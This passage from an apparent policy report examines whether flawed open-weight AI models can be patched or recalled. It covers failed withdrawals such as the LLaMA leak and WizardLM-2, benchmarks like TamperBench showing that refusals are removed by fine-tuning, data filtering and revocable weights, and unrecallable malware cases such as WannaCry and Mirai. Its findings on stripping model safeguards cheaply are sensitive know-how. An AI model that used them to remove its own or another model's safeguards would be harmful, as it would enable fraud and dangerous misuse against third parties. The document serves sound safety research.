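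The best evidence on timing comes from hosted models, which providers shut down on announced dates. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 code changes in which open-source projects replaced a model that had since been retired. Developers made 72% of the changes after the shutdown. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after its announcement. Not all of these projects had stopped working. Of the genuine replacements made after a shutdown, the researchers classed 40% as repairs to working products and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakage. Downloaded weights have no shutdown date, so their holders never face a deadline to replace them.

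These figures allow a rough estimate with the exposure formula from the discussion of software patches. Among the developers who reacted to a shutdown, 9% made the change within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months, which roughly fits a half-life *h* of 80 days. If a fifth of the holders of an open-weight model never replace a flawed version (the fifth is a guess) and the rest do so at that pace, the average copy is exposed for about 161 days in the first year. That is much longer than the 37 days in the software illustration, but publishing the corrected version still removes more than half of the exposure. The true exposure may well be higher, because the developers in the study had lost access to the old model and the holders would not.

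### Holders who want to keep the flaw

With a third-party-harming flaw, the holders who matter most, such as fraudsters, will refuse the fix. Among these holders the share that never updates, *r*, is 100%, and the formula for the share still unpatched after *t* days becomes

1 + (1 − 1) × 2^(−t/h) = 1

Exposure no longer depends on the half-life, so delivering the new version faster makes no difference. Exposure over *T* days is *T*, or 365 days after one year and 730 after two.

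The average update rate across all holders of a model doesn't show whether the people misusing it have updated. Suppose 10,000 people have the model and 100 of them use it for fraud. If everyone else switches to the corrected version within a week, 99% of the copies are fixed, but the fraud continues as before. Patching 99% of web servers protects 99% of the attackers' potential victims. In the model example, the attackers use the remaining 1% of copies themselves, and their potential victims may never have heard of the model.

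The number of harmful copies can even grow after the fix, since anyone who has the old version can pass it on. Malicious holders may want a newer version because it is more capable, but they can usually remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Reducing the harm requires something other than a model update, such as arresting the fraudsters or making their messages easier to detect.

### Taking the old version back

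If malicious holders won't update, the developer might try to withdraw the old version. Bengio and colleagues conclude that once weights are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Three withdrawal attempts support this conclusion, although the developers differed in their reasons and effort.

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through torrents. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no single website can take the file down. Somebody also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page for the model on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

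On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about material that it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, made up of one project and other users' copies of it. The removal had no effect on the torrents or on copies people had already downloaded. Meta had never meant to make the model public, so the case also shows that a staged release gives little protection if an approved recipient passes the file on.

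Microsoft acted soon after releasing WizardLM-2 but could not fully withdraw it. The team announced the model on April 15, 2024, and said the next day that it had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, according to a report on Slashdot. Microsoft's policies require a Deployment Safety Board to approve each model before publication. The company removed the model from GitHub and Hugging Face, but others had already downloaded it. One user reposted the smaller version on Hugging Face with a note that these were the weights Microsoft had taken down, and OctoAI kept offering the larger version to its customers.

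The WizardLM team had published the model under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute it, so Microsoft probably had little legal basis to demand the copies' removal. In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month for one copy of the larger model. These downloads may have done no harm, since Microsoft withdrew the model because nobody had done the test, not because the model had failed it. But if a later test had found something dangerous, Microsoft would have had no more power to remove the copies.

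Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, almost two years after releasing it. By then, people were already using it to make sexual images of children. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. By September 7, a group of users had put an identical copy on the same site. In November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy, a count that normally covers the past month. That December, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the model "still circulates widely".

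### What delisting achieves

Each of these withdrawals was a delisting rather than a recall. It ended new downloads from one place, but copies that people already had kept working. Delisting still has some value, mainly because most people look for a model in the obvious place and may not look much further.

aki0327, a user on Hugging Face's forum, wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a training project and found an error page where the model used to be. The user assumed there was a problem with the licence agreement and asked the site to reset it. Somebody explained that the page had been deleted and gave the address of the identical copy. If Hugging Face had removed that copy too, the user might have chosen a newer model. Bengio and colleagues think that removal from the main platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones.

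The download counts are consistent with the removal having some effect. The old page had over six million downloads in a month before the removal, and the replacement had 2.36 million about 15 months later. But newer image generators had also come out by then, and some people may have moved to other sites. The counts also include repeated downloads by automated systems, so neither figure is the number of people who downloaded the model.

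No platform tried very hard to remove the model in this case. A Hugging Face spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company had not taken the model down itself, and the company later allowed the copy. Civitai kept offering the model and said it would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. In an article in Fortune (2023), David Thiel, who had investigated the training data at Stanford, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. That would require the large platforms to act together and keep removing copies as users uploaded them again.

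Users who want a model enough will organise to save it. In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would ban models fine-tuned to make images of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Users set up a Discord channel to archive the models, and 404 Media found that they had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Advance notice helps a business that needs to replace a model, but it also gives people time to copy models a platform is trying to remove.

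Hosting companies may have more influence over large models than over small ones. The larger WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters, or weights, which is far too many for an ordinary home computer. If hosting companies refused to run such a model, most people could no longer use it, even if they had the file. Criminals with money could still rent the necessary computers and run it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small enough to run on a home computer with a decent graphics card, so hosts have much less control over it.

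When a flaw harms the model's users, delisting the flawed version and releasing a corrected one work well together. New users find only the corrected file, and existing holders who return to the page see that something has changed, so fewer flawed copies remain as holders update. When a flaw harms third parties, delisting can keep the model from people who would misuse it if it were easy to find but wouldn't search for it elsewhere, though it doesn't stop people who already have a copy.

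### The comparison with open-source software

Many companies nevertheless think open weights can make AI safer, and cite open-source software as the precedent. In the letter of July 24, 2026, Microsoft and 24 other signatories recalled that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories argue that the United States faces a similar choice with AI. They wrote that many teams can find and repair flaws in open models, "just as open-source software demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". By August, Amazon, Google and OpenAI had also signed.

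The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, signed the letter and three days later set out its own version in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The foundation argues that open source succeeded because anyone can inspect the code, find flaws and fix them. It says shared tools, public review and coordinated handling of flaws made that software more secure, and that AI now needs the same practices.

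The foundation also points out that an AI agent consists of more than a model. An agent has a harness, the software that gives the model information and lets it take actions, and guardrails that limit those actions. The open-source comparison works for the harness because it is ordinary code. If it lets an agent delete files without permission, a volunteer can add a check, others can review the change, and users can install the new release.

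Merging outside repairs works less well for weights than for code. When a volunteer repairs an open-source program, the maintainers read the changed lines, test them and add them to the next release, alongside changes from hundreds of other people. An outsider can also improve a model by fine-tuning it, but the result is a separate version whose changes nobody can review line by line. If one group fine-tunes a model to give better medical advice and another to resist a jailbreak, the developer can't combine the two and be confident of keeping both improvements. People do combine models by averaging their weights, but they then have to test the result to learn what it does.

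A programmer can also change open-source code and rebuild the program. But most AI developers don't release their training data and code, so an outsider can't remove a harmful data set and repeat the original training.

Models and open-source software also differ in cost. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, notes that open-source software depends largely on contributed labour, which takes little except the contributors' time. Training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Artzi is sympathetic to open models and relies on them for research, but asks who will pay for the training. If a flaw requires a new model, volunteers' time alone is not enough to produce one.

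Supporters of open weights have a reasonable answer to some of this, which is that a holder can repair its own copy even if nobody else uses the repaired version. A bank that finds its chatbot giving customers bad advice can fine-tune its copy, test the result on its customers' questions, and start using it without waiting for the developer. The bank can also ignore the developer's next version if it is worse for the bank's purposes. OctoAI was able to test WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it because OctoAI had its own copy.

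Keeping an old version can be valuable. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from the major providers. By June 2026, 34% of the papers had used at least one model that its provider had since shut down. For 1,348 of them, every closed model they used had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Researchers who use open weights can save the file and run it again in ten years. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days because of a government order that did not concern most of them, and no such order could have disabled a downloaded copy.

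How much maintenance holders can do themselves depends partly on the model's size. Among the open-weight models of known size in the same study, the median model had eight billion parameters, small enough for a university group to run and fine-tune without much trouble. The largest models need far more equipment and expertise. A small company that uses one will probably depend on a hosting company, and so may lose access to the old version when the host stops offering it.

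This answer is strongest for flaws that harm the user, because the holder who suffers from the flaw can also fix it. When a flaw harms third parties, the bank's repair doesn't protect anyone from a fraudster, who is just as free to change, test and keep the model.

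## Whether safeguards can be built to survive release

Any protection against such a holder has to be in the weights at release and survive whatever the holder does to them. Trained refusals, the safeguard that most open-weight models come with, do not meet the second requirement.

### Why trained refusals don't last

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Refusals come from a much smaller amount of training afterwards. If the pretraining text included material about explosives, training the model to decline questions about explosives changes its answers but leaves that information in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper"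 over abilities that mostly remain.

Removing refusals by fine-tuning takes little work because the model doesn't have to learn any chemistry, only to stop declining.

Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge as well, through unlearning, which is extra training after pretraining. But most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than erase it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them, and calls the available safeguards for open-weight models "immature".

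Many modified models are already in circulation. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, and 8,164 compressed copies. These counts are approximate because an AI model did the sorting.

### The test of 21 models

The broadest test of how well refusals survive tampering is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo, the research group FAR.AI and several other institutions. *TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight language models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

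The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Most were attacks that a malicious holder might attempt, but two were fine-tuning that someone might do for a harmless purpose. For each model and kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

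They also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning, and counted only trials in which its score fell by no more than a tenth. Without this rule the results would have been misleading, because careless fine-tuning can ruin a model. When the researchers aimed only for harmful answers, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to every request but be of little use to anyone.

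All 21 models failed, each with a worst result above 0.74. The models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models were fairly compliant before any tampering, including a Mistral model that scored 0.64. In a smaller set of trials, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, so larger models don't appear to be safer in this respect.

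Harmless fine-tuning raised the scores too, though by less. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to take medical notes could therefore weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) lists email scams, disinformation and instructions for making hazardous chemicals among the possible results. The evidence is stronger for scams and disinformation. A scammer mostly needs a model that writes well and doesn't refuse, which is close to what the test measured. Instructions for making a chemical also have to be correct, and a small model's answer may be convincing but wrong.

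### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. In one approach, the developer fine-tunes the model during training as an attacker might, sees how the safeguards fail, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack works less well. Another approach, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject so that it can't produce a coherent answer.

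Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning have performed much worse than their inventors claimed. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last for only several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. One reason may be that developers train a model against a few kinds of attack, and anyone who has the weights can use a different one.

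Hossain and colleagues found the same gap. Of the five specially defended models, the most resistant lowered the worst score by 0.12. But its general test score before tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version, so few people would want to use it. The team also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

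Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 fine-tuning steps on data with only 2% harmful examples. In the best case, a defence reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That attack resembles a company fine-tuning a model on data that happens to include a few bad examples. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth doing for well-meaning holders, even if a fraudster can get past it.

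### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The main alternative is to remove the dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model doesn't learn it. Someone with the weights who then removes the refusals has a model that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the information to answer them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with biology related to bioweapons. The researchers tested for facts, harmless in themselves, that a model with dangerous knowledge would probably also know.

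The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms and keeps those with fewer than two matches, which were about 92% of documents. The rest go to a classifier that judges whether the document is really about the unwanted subject. Because the first stage takes little computation and clears most of the text, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, more than 8% of the total.

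The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the original. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly wore away the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison.

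But a filtered model can still use the missing facts if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the summary containing the answer. Anyone holding the weights could get a similar effect by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it a textbook. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the summary, but fine-tuning undid that. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

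It is hard to say how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts are better than beginners at searching for technical answers, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at researching it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

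The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that took part in this research. In its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, members of its safeguards team rated the available techniques and described the ratings as best guesses. They considered the two most important to be filtering the training data and audits in which testers have full access to the model. They also saw some value in supplying filters and monitors alongside the weights to protect against accidents and unskilled misuse.

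### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many. They had trained their models on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as much text as they used in the attack. Someone with the weights who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000 by leaving the computer on longer.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 in computing time, assuming that whoever holds the model knows how to fine-tune it and already has suitable text. The text may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and that collection, together with its test questions, had cost its creators over $200,000. Someone who wanted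 to teach a model dangerous biology would need experts to find and check the material.

For some models, though, the missing data is freely available. Biologists use models trained on protein sequences instead of text for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models with and without proteins from viruses. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at most others, and the difference grew with model size. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, the computing time for this cost at most about $80.

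They did not count the cost of finding the data, since most of it is public. They measured general performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Still, the result suggests that filtering training data protects a model only to the extent that people can't get the missing data elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues propose also controlling access to the most sensitive data. They found some support for this, since a model trained without data on one family of viruses learned little about it from the others.

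### Suppressing or isolating the knowledge during training

Filters always miss something, so several groups have tried to supplement them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of a large collection of web text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it.

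At about one billion parameters, undoing this safeguard took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the filter alone. In the smallest model tested, it took only three times as much, so the method may become more useful as models grow. The safeguard barely reduced general ability, though it had a larger effect on biology, which overlaps with medicine. Even so, someone with the weights would need only about two million tokens of medical text, roughly the length of 17 novels, to undo it.

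Another idea is to let the model learn the dangerous subject, but in a part of the network that the developer can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's weights for biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero. The method helps with labelling mistakes, because biology text that the labels missed still tended to change the reserved weights most. However, it made training about 6% less efficient.

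The table below shows how many tokens of fine-tuning it took to bring each model back to the level of one trained on everything.

| Study | Subject removed | Parameters | To undo unlearning | To undo filtering | To undo the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

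Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model they had already filtered, which is why unlearning did slightly better than filtering in their row. The difference between the rows is more striking, with filtering lasting more than 800 times as long in one study as in the other, even though both groups used the same kind of measure. We learn little from a developer's claim that a safeguard withstands a given number of tokens unless we also know the model, the subject and the text used in the attack.

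By this measure, reserved weights were no more durable than strict filtering. Their main advantage is that one training run can produce several models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and nuclear physics. A developer could keep the virology module in a hosted model for approved researchers and delete it from the weights it publishes. In models of up to five billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject.

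Roland and colleagues tested this against fine-tuning on only about half a million tokens. They expect that someone with the weights and much more data or computing power could recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

### Why filtering suits biology better than coding

All of these methods work best when the harm depends on particular facts that come from a small and recognisable part of the training text. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is like this, because a model is unlikely to work out the details of an obscure laboratory technique from unrelated text.

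Filtering has worked less well at preventing toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on text without toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to trick than ordinary models. They suspect that this is because insulting someone takes no special knowledge. Writing a phishing message probably doesn't either. A model that can write a polite reminder for a bank can also write a fake one, so developers can't remove the ability by filtering out a particular set of documents.

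Coding is harder still, because the useful and harmful skills are largely the same. To notice a flaw like Heartbleed, a model has to understand how programs handle memory, and a defender needs the same understanding to write the fix. Removing enough training text to prevent the attack would leave a poor programming assistant, and the November 2025 update notes that strong coding ability is part of what makes AI systems valuable. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

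Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable modules, but they measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether it could find flaws in software. The main part of the network had also still learned ordinary programming.

Even in the sciences, a filter has to be broad. Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that removing a whole field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic, and they mention one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss that was ineffective. Broad filters also remove harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, fewer than half of the documents flagged by the filter in *Deep Ignorance* were about the unwanted subject. A filtered model will be less useful to vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge as people who want to make a biological weapon.

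*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that the provider of a hosted model could offer the public a version trained on filtered data and give trusted users the full version. With open weights, everyone gets the same file, so a developer can't use filtering to keep knowledge from dishonest users without also keeping it from honest ones.

### Weights that a developer could revoke

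Some engineers have proposed a different protection that would let people run a model on their own machines but not copy it. If it worked, the developer might be able to recall the model.

Most of these proposals rely on encryption. In the design that *Tessera* (2026) describes, the developer encrypts the weights with a secret key, then locks that key so that it can only be opened with a second key built into one device's chip. The chip decrypts the weights only for an approved program, in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using similar hardware for licences, so that a customer couldn't move the weights to another machine.

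Many processors already have protected areas of this kind, called enclaves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that someone elsewhere can check that an enclave is genuine and running the expected code. A developer could make that check before sending a key. It could also send keys that expire after a month, and stop renewing them if the model turned out to be dangerous.

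Each version depends on the holder being unable, or unwilling, to do something.

| Proposal | How the developer would revoke the model | What it assumes about the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal licence with an end date | Demand that holders delete it | Has a known identity and respects the licence |
| Weights encrypted for one device | Refuse keys for further devices | Can't get the key or the weights out of the chip |
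| Key that expires | Stop renewing it | Also can't turn back the device's clock or block the expiry |
| Authorisation built into the model | Withhold authorisation | Can't retrain the model to work without it |
| Part of the model kept on a server | Switch off the server | Can't rebuild the missing part |

The fourth proposal responds to a weakness in the second and third. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that an enclave protects a model only while the model is inside it, and that a working copy that gets out is as usable as any other. It suggests making the model itself useless without authorisation. But someone who obtains such a model could try to make it work again by fine-tuning it, much as people use fine-tuning to remove refusals.

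In all five cases, the assumption is safest for a holder who would have cooperated anyway. A bank probably won't take a chip apart to extract the weights. A criminal group or a government might, and it would have the device for as long as the work took. It would also need to succeed only once. If someone then posted the decrypted weights as a torrent, as someone did with LLaMA's weights, the developer could still revoke the protected copies but not the decrypted ones.

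*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the more extreme option of building the weights permanently into a chip's circuits. This would make copying much harder, but the developer could correct the model only by replacing the chip.

A locked model also lacks much of what people want from open weights. A holder can't freely examine or fine-tune it, and may lose access if the developer changes its mind or goes out of business. Casper and colleagues don't count these arrangements as open-weight releases. They also mention a method for running a model while it stays encrypted, but existing systems handle only tens of millions of parameters, and today's large models have many billions.

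They see a possible use for locked models as one step in a staged release. The developer could let people run the model on their own hardware for some months and watch for problems while it could still withdraw most copies. They doubt that this would be practical for many developers because it needs specialised hardware. If the developer later published the ordinary weights, it would also give up the power to revoke them.

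## Internet cases where recall was impossible

Some dangerous things on the internet could not be recalled or patched, such as leaked attack tools, the source code of malware (software written to do harm), and flawed devices that no update could reach. How people responded to them is a better guide to open weights than the history of patching.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released the Windows patch MS17-010. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large set of tools for attacking Microsoft's software, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). The tools appeared to come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw that the March patch had fixed. In *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), Microsoft listed nine of the tools as already dealt with and said three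 more did not work on any software version it still supported.

The NSA may have warned Microsoft about these flaws before the leak. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out that the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January, so the NSA had reason to expect the leak, and that Microsoft credited nobody with reporting the flaws. If the agency did warn Microsoft, the warning gave Windows users a month's head start.

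Many of them did not use it. On May 12, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking each one and demanding a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other public health services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and others shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The health service counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000.

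By then the patch had been out for 59 days. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it, but could not force them to. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

Within a day of the outbreak, Microsoft released the patch for Windows XP and two other old versions to everyone, a step that its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls "highly unusual". Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks* (2017) notes that Microsoft had ended support for most XP computers three years earlier. The emergency patch probably mattered less to English hospitals than the publicity suggested, because most of their infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available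 since March.

WannaCry stopped locking computers that same evening, after a security researcher set up a web address that the worm tried to contact before locking each computer. The address acted as a kill switch because the worm went no further if it got a response. But anyone with a copy of the worm could remove this check, much as users of Stable Diffusion could delete its content filter. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Released Guidance for WannaCrypt* soon mentioned reports of a second version without the kill switch.

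Nobody got EternalBlue back from the people who had downloaded it, and the lasting repairs were all to the computers it could attack. Owners installed the patch, and Microsoft updated its malware removal tool on May 22 to clean infected machines. According to the National Audit Office, even unpatched organisations could have kept the worm out by setting their firewalls properly. Some infections lingered. Between May 15 and mid-September, health officials identified 92 more organisations with systems that had contacted WannaCry's web address, though some of these may have been running security checks.

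### Mirai

Mirai, which appeared on August 1, 2016, mostly infected internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Many of these had no practical way to receive a patch, unlike the Windows computers that EternalBlue targeted, which Microsoft could patch.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how Mirai spread. An infected device contacted internet addresses more or less at random. When another device answered, Mirai tried ten logins from a list of 62, mostly factory settings such as "admin" or "123456". If one worked, Mirai reported the address to a server, and a separate program then logged in and installed Mirai. Within 20 hours, it had infected about 64,500 devices. The person controlling them could order them all to send traffic to one website until it stopped working. On September 21, one such attack hit Krebs on Security, a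 journalist's blog, with 623 gigabits of data per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site.

On September 30, Mirai's author posted the source code on a hacking forum. Antonakakis and colleagues later collected 1,028 samples of Mirai and its variants, and sorted the servers that controlled them into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but some groups were attacking one another's servers.

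Three weeks after the code came out, Mirai devices attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted sites including Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The orders came from a different group of servers than the one behind the Krebs attack. This group seems to have been the largest at its peak, yet its samples contained no apparent improvements to the malware. Another operator kept adding new passwords, but its group ranked only 19th in size. So people who had done little work of their own could cause serious damage with the published code.

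Other changes did increase infections. In late November, a new variant began using a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. The number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000, up from between 200,000 and 300,000 in September.

Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but the factory password remained, so Mirai could quickly reinfect it. A lasting repair required changing the password or the device's software. Many of the devices had no automatic updates and no screen to show a warning. Their makers usually didn't know who had bought them and had stopped supporting some of them. Owners had little reason to investigate, because their cameras still worked and the attacks targeted someone else, so they left the flaw in place as a malicious holder would, even though they meant no harm.

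Even so, the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, partly because of ordinary patching. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had lost service in the November attack, could update their routers automatically and did so quickly, although some routers may have needed a restart before the fix took effect.

Network operators probably account for much of the rest. Between September and February, infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica's network in Colombia and by 90% on VNPT's in Vietnam. Thousands of camera owners are unlikely to have changed their passwords at once, and Antonakakis and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that some operators stepped in. An operator can step in without changing anything on the cameras, for example by blocking the kind of connection Mirai used to log in. On a few other networks, including Telefónica's in Argentina, infections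 rose over the same months.

Arrests came too late to explain the fall. A journalist named Mirai's author in January 2017, and police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack on February 23, five days before the measurements ended. By then dozens of variants were circulating, and an arrest can stop one operator but not the rest.

### A flaw built into the chip

Even a maker with an excellent update system sometimes can't use it to fix a flaw. The boot ROM, the first code an iPhone runs when turned on, is part of the chip, so Apple can't change it after manufacture. On September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in this code. It worked on every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, hundreds of millions of devices, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019).

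In their security advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote that they knew of no practical fix and that only replacing the phone guaranteed safety. But an attacker needed to have the phone in hand and connect it to a computer, and restarting the phone undid the attacker's changes. Without the owner's passcode or fingerprint, the attacker still couldn't read the information that a separate part of the chip protects.

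Owners could reduce the risk but not repair the flaw. *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommended a long passcode of letters and numbers, and advised people at particular risk to move to a phone with Apple's A12 chip or a newer one. Some owners welcomed the flaw because it let them "jailbreak" their phones, or remove Apple's restrictions on what they could install.

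Replacing the phone remained sound advice for almost seven years. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that on June 18, 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for a different boot-ROM flaw in the A12 and A13 chips. It also requires physical access. The A14 and later chips don't have the flaw. The iPhone 11, which has an A13, will still get software updates for at least another year, according to TechSpot, but they won't fix the flaw.

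These flaws become less common as people buy new phones, which they would do anyway as batteries weaken and apps stop supporting older devices. Published weights don't wear out, so their holders have no such reason to replace them.

### DeCSS and the courts

Film studios scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999, the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen and two people he had met online took apart a licensed player program and worked out how to undo the scrambling, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Johansen seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player. But their program, DeCSS, also let anyone copy a film to a hard drive.

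The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc. v. Bunner* (2004) describes the industry's attempt to remove DeCSS from the internet. The program appeared online on October 6, 1999. In November, the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites remove the program or links to it, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December, the industry had found the program on, or linked from, at least 118 pages in 11 countries, and about 93 were still up.

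The licensing body for CSS sued on December 27. Programmers who objected to the lawsuit responded by trying to spread the code as widely as they could before trial. Some handed out disks at the courthouse or printed parts of the code on T-shirts, and others held contests for new ways to distribute it.

In January 2000 a California judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing DeCSS. The appeal court reversed that order four years later. The licensing body had relied on trade secret law, but hundreds of sites had already posted the program when the lawsuit began, so the court found that there was probably no secret left to protect. The judges were uneasy that an anonymous person with no money could destroy a valuable secret by posting it and leave the owner with nobody to sue.

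The studios did better in New York, where they sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, under a 1998 copyright law. That law bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection, whether or not the tools are secret. After a first court order in January 2000, Corley and the other defendants took the program down but kept linking to sites that had it, and Corley urged others to post it, according to the ruling on Leagle, a legal database. A final order that August banned the links as well, and the appeal court upheld it in November 2001. The law was different again in Norway, where a court cleared Johansen of piracy charges in January 2003 (PBS, 2003).

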